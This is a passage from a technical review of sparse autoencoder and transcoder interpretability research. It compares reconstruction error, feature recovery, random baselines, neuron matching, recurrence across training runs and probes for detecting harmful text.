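No design recovered the features perfectly. The best reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting when a feature was active, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.97. Because every feature in this data is a direction, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the gap to the SAEs and their training, not to the assumption that networks represent features as directions. Their SAEs had only one learned feature for every four real ones, though they argue the same is true of SAEs for language models.

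Korznikov and colleagues gave each SAE the correct L0 and as many learned features as there were real ones, 3,200. Some real features were much rarer than others. Four SAE designs all had an explained variance of 0.71, but the top-k SAE recovered 43% of the real features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones, as would be expected with squared error, because missing a feature that occurs once in 10,000 inputs adds very little to the average error.

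The usual ranking still has some value. The same team also ran their four designs on the SynthSAEBench data. The table sorts the results by explained variance, and the last column gives the average cosine similarity between true and learned features, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Feature recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 100 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| Top-k | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
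| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.840 | 0.375 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Sorting by recovery would swap only the third and fourth rows. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as further evidence that high explained variance can hide poor recovery. That is true of the absolute scores, but a researcher who chose the SAE with the lowest error would have chosen the one with the best recovery. The true L0 of this data is 34, and every design did better at an L0 of 100 than at 20, which fits the finding that setting L0 too low does more harm than setting it too high.

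Matryoshka SAEs have the worst recovery here at each L0, although they had the best in the original study. The two teams used different training settings and somewhat different measures of recovery. Whether lower error means truer features therefore seems to depend on which dictionaries are compared, and someone working on a real language model can't tell whether it does for the dictionaries they are comparing.

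Ranking dictionaries by another test would avoid some of these problems. In a study of 35 SAEs on the same kind of data, Chanin found that sparse-probing scores rose with the match to the true features, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87. But on the simplest tasks nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Spurious-correlation removal did worse, ranking a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real model, squared error distinguished between SAEs more consistently than any of the other tests. That precision helps explain its popularity, but doesn't show that an SAE with lower error has truer features.

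### Equal error can preserve different information

Two dictionaries with the same error and the same L0 can also differ in what they preserve. Deshpande proves this with a two-dimensional example. In a simple version, a layer's activity is (1, 0) on one text and (0, 1) on another. One SAE reconstructs these as (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another reconstructs them as (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both use one active feature per text and have a total squared error of 0.25.

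Now suppose a researcher trains a linear classifier to pick out the first text, with a suitable penalty on large weights. Its output for that text is 0.5 on both the original activity and the second reconstruction, but only 0.2 on the first reconstruction. A classifier for the second text gives the opposite result. Neither SAE is better overall, so the choice depends on what the researcher wants to detect.

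Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra loss term to preserve such classifiers. These SAEs distorted the classifiers' predictions about 11% less than ordinary SAEs with about the same reconstruction error. But some classifiers did worse, and sparse probing did not improve in one test on a Pythia model. The usual training loss therefore fails to preserve some useful information, but preserving it doesn't necessarily produce cleaner features.

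### Dictionaries with random parts

A different approach is to ask how well a dictionary can score if it is prevented from learning the right vectors. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs provide such a test. These are the results for JumpReLU versions with an L0 of 160, trained on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | What stays random | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 |
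| Soft-frozen decoder | Contribution vectors keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points | 0.79 |
| Frozen encoder | Detecting directions | 0.60 |
| Frozen decoder | Contribution vectors | 0.58 |

The soft-frozen version's description scores came within 0.03 of those from full training. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, there is practically no chance that any of its random starting points lies close enough to a given feature for this limited training to reach it. Korznikov and colleagues infer that an SAE can score well on the standard tests without finding the model's features.

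A cosine similarity of 0.8 still allows a vector to have 0.8 of its length along the random direction and 0.6 along any direction that training finds useful. Training could also change the detecting directions freely. A description test measures only when a feature fires, which depends on the detecting directions, so high description scores for this version are not very surprising. Freezing the encoder is a better test of whether random features look interpretable. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features in a BatchTopK SAE had description scores above 0.7.

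The frozen SAE's explained variance of 0.79 leaves 21% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the fully trained SAE, so its error is 40% higher. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on editing facts. Explained variance was therefore better than the other tests at distinguishing frozen dictionaries from fully trained ones.

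On the fact-editing test in Gemma's layer 12, the soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72. In the other two layers, nearly every version scored close to 0.5. The score averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing would also get 0.5. The results from those two layers are therefore weak evidence about any kind of SAE.

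Another possible defence of SAEs is that their learned features are meaningful only in groups. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with classifiers that could use five features at once, and the best frozen SAEs scored only 3% to 8% lower than the fully trained ones. They add that researchers label and edit features individually, so a defence that applies only to groups would not support this use. But they describe their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

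### Dictionaries for random models

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. In many settings, SAEs trained on randomised Pythia models had similar explained variance and description scores to SAEs trained on the trained models. Low reconstruction error is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

The SAEs may have found real structure in the random networks. Even in a random network, each token normally starts with the same vector every time it appears, and random layers may preserve much of that pattern. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE could be describing this simple computation correctly. When they gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector as a control, explained variance was often far lower and description scores fell to about chance. So the structure that the SAEs found in random models probably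 came from the text.

The two sets of features also differ, since only those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The scores aren't always similar, either. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in their one-layer model. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from untrained ones. Chess may be a special case, since its useful concepts are not necessarily rare in the way most words are.

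### What the remaining error costs

A dictionary with good features can still leave out something the language model needs. To measure this, researchers put the reconstruction into the model in place of the original activity and see how much its loss rises. They often report the result as

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

where "loss with zeros" is the model's loss when zeros replace the activity. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, use this version.

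Loss recovered can be misleadingly high when it is measured against zeros. Setting the whole residual stream to zero halfway through a model destroys almost everything the model has computed, so nearly any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose the original loss is 2, zeros raise it to 12, and an SAE raises it to 2.24. The SAE's score is 1 − 0.24/10, or about 98%. But early studies of scaling found that a tenfold increase in training compute lowers loss by very roughly 11%. By that estimate, a loss of 2.24 is what the model would have had with a tenth of its training compute. Replacing the activity with its average is usually a less destructive baseline, and *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports loss recovered against both baselines.

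In 2024, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued for reporting the loss of compute directly. Bushnaq guessed that inserting an SAE of the time into a residual stream typically left a model performing like one trained with 1% to 10% of its compute, or worse. The best result Bushnaq knew of was 10%, for an SAE with 16 million features that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4. Others replied that the right scaling curve is hard to find for most models, and that an SAE might be useful despite this much damage.

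Current results are hard to compare with that estimate because researchers still mostly report them in other units. The fully trained SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' 2026 study left 11% to 20% of the residual stream's variance unexplained. Replacing a single feed-forward layer can do much less damage. The best skip transcoder that Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained for Gemma-2-2B raised the loss by 0.53%, which under the same scaling assumption is equivalent to losing about 10% of the training compute. But a full replacement model needs a dictionary for every layer. If the damage added up over the model's 26 layers, the loss would rise by about 14%, equivalent to losing more than 90% of the compute. This is only a rough estimate, because errors in different layers could partly cancel or make each other worse.

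The size of a reconstruction error doesn't fully determine how much it changes the model's predictions, because some directions affect them more than others. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that SAE reconstructions changed GPT-2's predictions much more than random errors of the same size. Random errors may be too weak a baseline, since most of a random vector lies in directions that the model rarely uses. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat an SAE's error as harmless noise.

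Engels and colleagues found in the same year that a linear map from the original activations could predict much of the SAE's error. They called such error "dark matter" and suggested that it consists partly of features the SAE hasn't learned. For example, if an SAE has no feature for a particular disease, its error will contain that disease's direction whenever the disease comes up, and the map can learn to predict this. But an SAE that missed no features could also have predictable error. If it rebuilt every activation at 90% of its strength, a linear map could predict the error perfectly.

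If missing features are the main cause of reconstruction error, an SAE trained on a narrower range of text should miss fewer of them. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models on medical text only. On that kind of text, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs with the same number of features, and less of their error was linearly predictable. This supports the missing-feature explanation, although an SAE trained on medical text would be expected to do well on similar text. It would presumably do worse on other subjects, so the gain is most useful when researchers know in advance what they want to study.

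### Can a dictionary be certified?

An average rise in loss on test text doesn't by itself guarantee anything about new text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a guarantee that holds with high probability for new text of the same kind:

model's loss ≤ loss with SAE + average change in loss + penalty for unseen features + sampling margin

The first two terms on the right come from running the model with and without the SAE. For the third, the researchers collect every feature that is active on a set of calibration texts, then measure how often new text activates any other feature. The last term allows for the limited number of test texts.

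A certificate counts as informative here if its right-hand side is lower than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all met this standard. In Llama, later layers were much easier to certify, partly because the SAEs reconstructed them more accurately and partly because fewer layers remained to amplify the error. The difference between layers was much smaller in GPT-2.

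An SAE can pass this test even if it ruins the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits per token. Suppose an SAE raised a model's loss from 4 bits to 9. If the last two terms added 1 bit, the total would be 9 + 5 + 1 = 15 bits, which is below 15.6, so the SAE would still pass. The value of the bound is therefore more informative than whether the SAE passes.

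Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that testing the model directly gives a tighter bound on its loss, and that their own bound is meant to show whether the SAE preserves the model's predictions. They don't claim that it shows whether the features are interpretable or have the right causal roles. The bound can't show this, because any set of units that gives an exact reconstruction, including arbitrary mixtures of neurons, would leave the loss unchanged.

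Korznikov and colleagues propose a more direct check of whether the features are real. Anyone who introduces a new SAE design would also train the three frozen versions on the same data and report the gap between their scores and the new design's on each test. A large gap would show that the scores depend on what the SAE learned, though the learned features could still be mixtures like those in the 50-feature model. The team hasn't yet run this check on transcoders.

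## Whether learned features come from the layer or from training the dictionary

Transcoders allow a more direct check than frozen baselines do, because the layer a transcoder approximates already has neurons to compare with the learned features. A feature that matches one of these neurons clearly came from the layer. A feature that matches none may represent something spread across several neurons, or it may exist only in the transcoder.

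### Matching features to neurons

Ye and colleagues compared the 16,384 features of a transcoder with the 9,216 neurons of the layer it imitates, layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. They matched each feature to the neuron whose value vector had the highest cosine similarity to the feature's contribution vector. They called a pair aligned if the similarity was above 0.9 and unaligned if it was below 0.3. Annotators had first checked small samples and found that pairs with higher similarity more often responded to the same things.

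Only 3.2% of the transcoder's features had an aligned neuron, while 66% were unaligned. 41% of the neurons had no feature with a similarity of 0.3 or higher.

Ye and colleagues offer two explanations. The transcoder may have split the neurons' outputs into simpler parts, none of which points in the same direction as a whole neuron's output. Or it may have learned features that the layer doesn't have. One annotator judged 28% of a sample of unaligned features to be conceptual, close to the 32% for aligned pairs, so the unaligned features were not simply noise. But SAEs also find readable features in models with random weights, so this result doesn't rule out the second explanation.

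Either explanation could produce a low similarity. If a contribution vector is an equal mixture of n neurons' value vectors, all at right angles to each other, its similarity to each of them is 1/√n. This is 0.5 for four neurons and 0.29 for twelve. The twelve-neuron feature would count as unaligned even though it consists entirely of neurons.

### Features that copy one neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski found many more matches in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026). They had noticed that circuits built from transcoder features and circuits built from neurons often contained units with the same role. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its detecting direction and contribution vector both closely match those of the same neuron.

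In a gated layer, a neuron has two input vectors, the gate g and the linear input u, so it isn't obvious which direction to compare with a feature's detecting direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider only strong activations. These mostly have a positive gate signal, and the smoothed ReLU barely changes large positive numbers, so the activation is close to a plain product:

(x·g)(x·u) = ¼ [(x·(u + g))² − (x·(u − g))²]

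The activation is therefore strongly positive when the input lies along u + g, and strongly negative when it lies along the difference of the two vectors. If both signals are 4, the squared sum is 64, the squared difference is 0, and the activation is 16. If the gate signal is 4 and the linear one is −4, the squared sum is 0, the squared difference is 64, and the activation is −16. Each pole of the neuron thus has its own detecting direction, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two poles as separate units.

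They looked for neuron features in 13 public transcoders, seven of which are shown in the table. The two middle columns describe a single layer two-thirds of the way through the model, with a similarity cutoff of 0.6. The last two are averages over each half of the model, with a cutoff of 0.7. "Activity" means the share of all feature activations that came from neuron features.

| Language model | Share of dictionary | Share of activity | Activity, first half | Activity, second half |
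|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 24% | 34% |

Neuron features are a minority of every dictionary, but they are active so often that they account for much of a transcoder's activity on a typical token. With the stricter cutoff, they supplied more than half of the activity in the later layers for 7 of the 13 transcoders. Their share usually rises with depth, although it falls in Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. They make up a larger share of the dictionary in the largest Gemma 3 model than in the smallest, partly because all four dictionaries have about 262,000 features while the larger models have more neurons to copy.

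When a feature's contribution vector closely matches a neuron's value, the two usually fire on the same text. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well the neuron's activation predicted when the feature was active in such pairs. The median score was 0.977, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But 29% of the pairs scored below 0.7, mostly those whose detecting directions matched poorly. Comparing only the contribution vectors, as Ye and colleagues did, can therefore pair units that fire on different text.

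A neuron feature also fires less often than the neuron it matches. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often.

### Why the two studies found different amounts of overlap

Ye and colleagues' cutoff of 0.9 is stricter than 0.6 or 0.7, but this can't explain most of the difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski also counted how many neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B had a matching contribution vector. With a cutoff of 0.9, 56% of neurons had a match in a dictionary of about 32,000 features, and 86% had one in a dictionary of about 256,000. The corresponding figure in Ye and colleagues' study was 5.7%.

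Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the two signs of a gated neuron. Ye and colleagues searched for the feature most similar to each neuron's value, so a feature that copied the negative pole, which points exactly the opposite way, would have counted as a poor match. Their transcoder also couldn't copy every pole, because the layer has 18,432 of them, about 2,000 more than the transcoder has features. And they studied a layer halfway through the model, where neuron features tend to be less common than in later layers.

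The two studies also weight features differently. Ye and colleagues counted every feature once. In the Gemma 3 4B transcoder, the 8.9% of features that copy a neuron account for 63.8% of the activity, so they are active, on average, about 18 times as often as the other features. A dictionary can therefore consist mostly of features that don't copy a neuron, even if most of what is active at any moment does.

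Some features may be unaligned because imitating a layer is hard. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new gated layer to imitate one in Gemma 3 4B. The new layer had the same design and number of neurons, so a perfect copy was possible. It left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but 27% of the original neurons still had no close counterpart. A version with an eighth as many neurons matched fewer than 1% of the originals and still explained about 85% of the variance, so good reconstruction is possible with almost none of the original neurons.

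### Comparing slopes

Shabalin and Piotrowski next tested whether the features that don't match neurons capture anything about how the layer computes. Their first test compares Jacobians, which are tables of the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate.

The toy layer from the start maps the input (1, 2) to (−1, 5). If the first input coordinate rises by 0.1, the output becomes (−0.9, 5.1). A transcoder with a single feature that detects the direction (1, 2) and contributes a multiple of (−1, 5) can reproduce the original output exactly. But the same change in the input moves the transcoder's output to (−1.02, 5.1), so the first output coordinate falls when it should rise. Comparing the slopes of the layer and the transcoder reveals this mistake, which reconstruction error on the input (1, 2) would miss.

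In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's was about 0.3. The transcoder's neuron features alone scored the same, while all its other features together scored only about 0.05. Results were similar in the later layers of the other Gemma 3 transcoders, except the last few. The strongest neurons, used without any dictionary training, matched or beat the complete transcoder.

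A feature that evenly combined four active neurons would score as well on this test as a feature that copied one of them, at least if the neurons' vectors were at right angles and their slopes were equal. So the test does not reward only copies of neurons, even though the layer's Jacobian is a sum over neurons, and the low score is evidence that most of the other features are not accurate combinations of a few active neurons.

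The Jacobian results are weaker evidence that transcoders are useless, because a Jacobian gives equal weight to every direction in which the input could change, including those in which it hardly varies on real text. Training doesn't push a transcoder to learn the slopes in those directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they tested only the Jacobian's slopes, not how a transcoder responds to larger interventions.

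Shabalin and Piotrowski's case study of arithmetic includes interventions. Earlier in 2026, Feucht and colleagues had found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that are important for addition. Switching these neurons off cut the model's accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the output, and 63 of these align closely with neurons.

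| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 24 less aligned features | No noticeable change |
| The 63 closely aligned features | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski think the 24 less aligned features are probably artifacts of incomplete training, because removing them had no noticeable effect. But removing them along with the 63 closely aligned features reduced accuracy by 45 points more than removing the 63 alone. The 24 may be redundant while the closely aligned features are intact, but matter once those are removed.

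### Training the dictionary again

If features come from the layer, a second training run should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They paired each feature with one in the other SAE and called it shared if its detecting direction and contribution vector both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to the same counterpart.

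By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features for a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When the team trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The shared fraction was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training.

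Many of the features found by only one SAE were still interpretable. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A judge model scored 0.865 at predicting when this feature fired from its description, but the closest match in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the model's activity rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

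Shabalin and Piotrowski applied a similar test to top-k transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active features per token.

| Features in transcoder | Found again in a second run | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About 90% of neuron features reappeared at each transcoder size. Of the other features, about 9% reappeared in the smallest transcoder and 1% in the largest. The largest had 22,000 recurring features in total, close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that making transcoders larger adds few features that training reliably produces.

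That holds for their top-k transcoders, but their JumpReLU transcoders behaved differently. One with about 262,000 features had about 13,000 neuron features, and 67,000 of its features reappeared in a second run, so at least 54,000 recurring features matched no neuron. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's summary that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they have not explained these unmatched features.

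### Why a feature might not reappear

Part of the answer may be that some features barely change during training. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features' final detecting directions with the random directions they started from. In a top-k transcoder, neuron features kept almost none of their starting directions. For other features, the median similarity to the starting direction was 0.48, and for many it was above 0.8.

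Random starting points contain no information about the language model, so staying close to them counts against a feature. It also weakens the test of recurrence. Suppose two runs learn exactly the same direction, but each feature keeps a similarity of 0.6 to its own random start. The two random starts are nearly at right angles, so the similarity between the finished features is only 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, which fails the cutoff of 0.7. The same happens whenever both features keep a similarity above about 0.55 to their starts, and a large share of the top-k transcoder's features do.

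What remains of the random start also makes it harder for a feature to qualify as a neuron feature. If a detecting direction keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random start, it can't have a similarity much above 0.6 to any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe their three tests as independent evidence, but the last two overlap, and the researchers acknowledge that their definition of neuron features isn't robust for this reason. The JumpReLU result fits this explanation. JumpReLU transcoders normally start with much shorter random vectors, so less of the random start remains, and far more of their features reappear. In a version with longer starting vectors, most features still in use had also turned well away from their starting points.

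The starting point can also make learned features more similar to neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started their transcoders' detecting directions at the neurons' own directions, the share of features that ended with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. These transcoders also reached the same loss faster. The number of neuron features in a transcoder therefore depends partly on the training recipe.

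Features can also fail to reappear because several dictionaries describe the same activity equally well. Suppose a plane contains many closely spaced features, and an SAE can use only three directions in it. One run might choose directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might choose 60, 180 and 300. Both sets cover the same plane, but the closest pairs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the two runs appear to share no features.

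In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, changing only the random start, and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they returned in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%. The unstable features rarely matched individually across runs, but as a group they occupied much the same subspace in every run.

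Gerasimov and colleagues then tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and SAEs found nearly all of them in every run. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and each feature that SAEs learned there reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Real features can therefore look unstable, though the researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has the same cause.

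In GPT-2, removing a set of unstable features changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were also more likely to respond to things like word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

The study included a comparison that bears directly on reconstruction error. These are the results for SAEs with 16,384 features:

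| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The SAE with the lowest error had the least repeatable features. Allowing a top-k SAE more active features raised both its explained variance and its share of unstable features. This trade-off may be avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the most stable features of many runs, and it reconstructed the activity almost as well as an ordinary one.

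Recurrence can also distinguish a trained model from a random one. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although automated descriptions of the features could still score well. A feature that reappears is therefore more likely to reflect something the language model learned. But these SAEs were trained on the residual stream, and the team compared only contribution vectors, so the percentages don't apply to the feed-forward transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested.

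### Better predictions despite worse reconstruction

A dictionary could also contain features that are faithful to the layer's activity but have little effect on what the model does. To check for this, Shabalin and Piotrowski put a sparse version of each feed-forward layer into the model and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the original ones. They used KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

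Shabalin and Piotrowski used a trained matrix to adjust the combined output of the strongest neurons. In every model they tested, the adjusted output matched the original predictions better than transcoders did, even though its reconstruction error was higher. Further corrections reduced the error but didn't improve the predictions. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn helps them reconstruct activity that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

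Suppose a layer's output has two coordinates and the later layers ignore the second. A method that is off by 3 only in the second coordinate has a squared error of 9 but doesn't affect the predictions, while a method that is off by 1 only in the first has a squared error of 1 but may change them.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to transcoders, though. The correction matrix was trained to match the model's predictions as well as its activity, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct the activity. The matrix is also large, with about 6.6 million learned numbers for each layer of Gemma 3 4B, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't report giving the transcoders the same correction. The result shows that the strongest neurons keep enough information for good predictions, but it is less clear that they keep more than transcoders do.

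Another of their tests favoured some transcoders. They built circuits for 30 prompts and measured how much of the influence on the prediction passed through the chosen units rather than through error terms. At an L0 between 10 and 100, circuits from Gemma Scope 2 transcoders captured more of this influence than circuits of neurons, but circuits from top-k transcoders didn't.

### What single neurons leave out

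Transcoders show their clearest advantage in detecting specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health", and searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for a unit that detected each one. The negative examples contained only one of the two words, so a unit couldn't succeed by recognising "security" alone.

Neurons scored 0.988 out of 1 on average, but the text on which each chosen unit fired most strongly contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. A neuron can respond slightly more to "social security" than to "national security", which is enough for a classifier, without being a detector for the phrase, because it may respond most strongly to something else.

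The figure depends on the type of transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, it was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder and only 2.6% for an ordinary top-k one, although their classification scores were similar. The number of neurons in the model also matters. In a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, neurons in the routed experts matched the phrase 20.1% of the time.

Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the language model itself represents these phrases as separate features. The phrases appear in the text, so a transcoder with enough spare features could learn to detect each one and record the layer's average response to it, even if the layer produced that response with neurons that each do several things.

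Neurons did better on broader properties, such as sentiment or language. The team ran 113 classification tasks on nine pairings of a model with a dictionary, and chose the single best unit for each task. Neurons did better on between 70 and 87 of the tasks in every pairing. But this is limited evidence because, as the phrase results show, a unit can separate two classes of text without mainly representing the difference between them.

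At weaker activations, neurons also lose more interpretability than transcoder features do. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, point out that many SAE features, too, are interpretable only when they fire strongly. They trained dictionaries whose features could only be on or off, which were easier to interpret but had higher reconstruction error.

One small case shows how a transcoder can make neurons clearer. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B the Russian word for "red" and asked for a translation. In layer 22, three neurons responded to the word, and none of them was simply about red:

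- One fired on "red" but also on "transparent".
- One fired on many colours and on the word "color".
- One fired on words that look or sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

A top-k transcoder for the same layer had features that responded only to "red" in their strongest examples. One feature's contribution vector had a similarity of 0.73 to the first neuron's value. Its similarity to a weighted sum of four neurons was 0.85, with the largest weights on the "red or transparent" neuron and the colour neuron. This looks like the finer decomposition that Ye and colleagues had suggested. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the layer lacked this decomposition and had only copies of the three neurons in its circuit.

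Some evidence suggests that such links to neurons are common. When a feature in one of the team's transcoders was active, the neuron that matched it best was among the 128 strongest in the layer 64% of the time. A randomly chosen neuron would be among them about 1% of the time. The transcoder's features therefore tend to fire together with related neurons, even if their vectors don't closely match those of the neurons.

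Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a transcoder in which every feature belongs to one neuron and can be active only when that neuron is among the strongest. It left 22.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 19.5% for an ordinary transcoder. So dividing up the contexts in which neurons fire can achieve most of a transcoder's accuracy. That doesn't mean ordinary transcoders work this way, and the slope test suggests that many of their features don't follow the layer's computation closely.

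### Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers at once, which gives the transcoder another way to depart from the original computation. Lange and colleagues demonstrated this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* with a small hand-built model. The model takes four inputs, a to d, and checks whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second layer combines the results.

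The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. Anyone reading the circuit would conclude that the second layer did nothing with the first layer's results, but the model needs that step to compute the answer.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Activating a new feature in a later layer adds a full penalty, while having an already active feature also write to that layer adds little. One common version of the penalty depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. If one feature writes vectors of length one to four layers, their combined length is √4, or 2, whereas four separate features, each writing one such vector, would have a total length of 4.

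Real language models show signs of the same problem. Lange and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 used more than three times as many features in its first layer as in later ones. Transcoders for individual layers, otherwise trained similarly, used about the same number in every layer. For Gemma-2-2B's completion of a standard software licence, the cross-layer circuit suggested that the model only looked up memorised text, while the circuit from individual transcoders also included general features for lists of verbs. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the disagreement shows only that at least one account is wrong or incomplete.

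Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two public cross-layer transcoders. The less a feature resembled a neuron in its own layer, the more of its output it wrote to later layers. They consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, a neuron writes only to its own layer's output, so a feature that closely copies one would be expected to write mostly there too. If neurons in several layers strengthen the same signal, a single feature that writes to all those layers could be a fair summary of them.

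Matching the original model's output doesn't show whether a replacement model's features come from the layer or from training, because researchers usually force the match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when researchers study a prompt, they keep the original attention patterns and add a correction for each layer's error. The replacement then reproduces the original model's activity on that prompt exactly, whether or not its features follow the same steps.

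## Which approach is more useful in practice

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary could be a better tool than a layer's own neurons, even if its features don't follow the steps the layer computes. Researchers can compare the two on tasks whose outcomes they can measure without agreeing on what a true feature is, such as catching harmful text, changing what a model writes about, or finding a behaviour that someone has trained into it. On these tasks, they can also compare both approaches with methods that use neither neurons nor dictionaries.

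### Detecting harmful text

The usual tool for detecting a concept is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples of a model's activity. A linear probe learns one direction and scores a text by how far the text's activity vector points in that direction. If the vectors have 4,096 dimensions and there are only 50 examples, many directions will separate the examples perfectly but do badly on new text. An SAE might help because one of its features may already match the concept, in which case the labels are needed only to identify that feature.

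Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE-based probes with ordinary probes on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They included conditions that ought to favour SAEs, such as very few examples, wrong labels, and test text unlike the training text. SAE-based probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes didn't reliably improve the results. An SAE computes its features from the same activations that an ordinary probe reads, so it can't add information, though it can make existing information easier to find.

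Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without using labels. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search made the selection based on the passages that made each neuron fire most, its automated description and its J-lens reading. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

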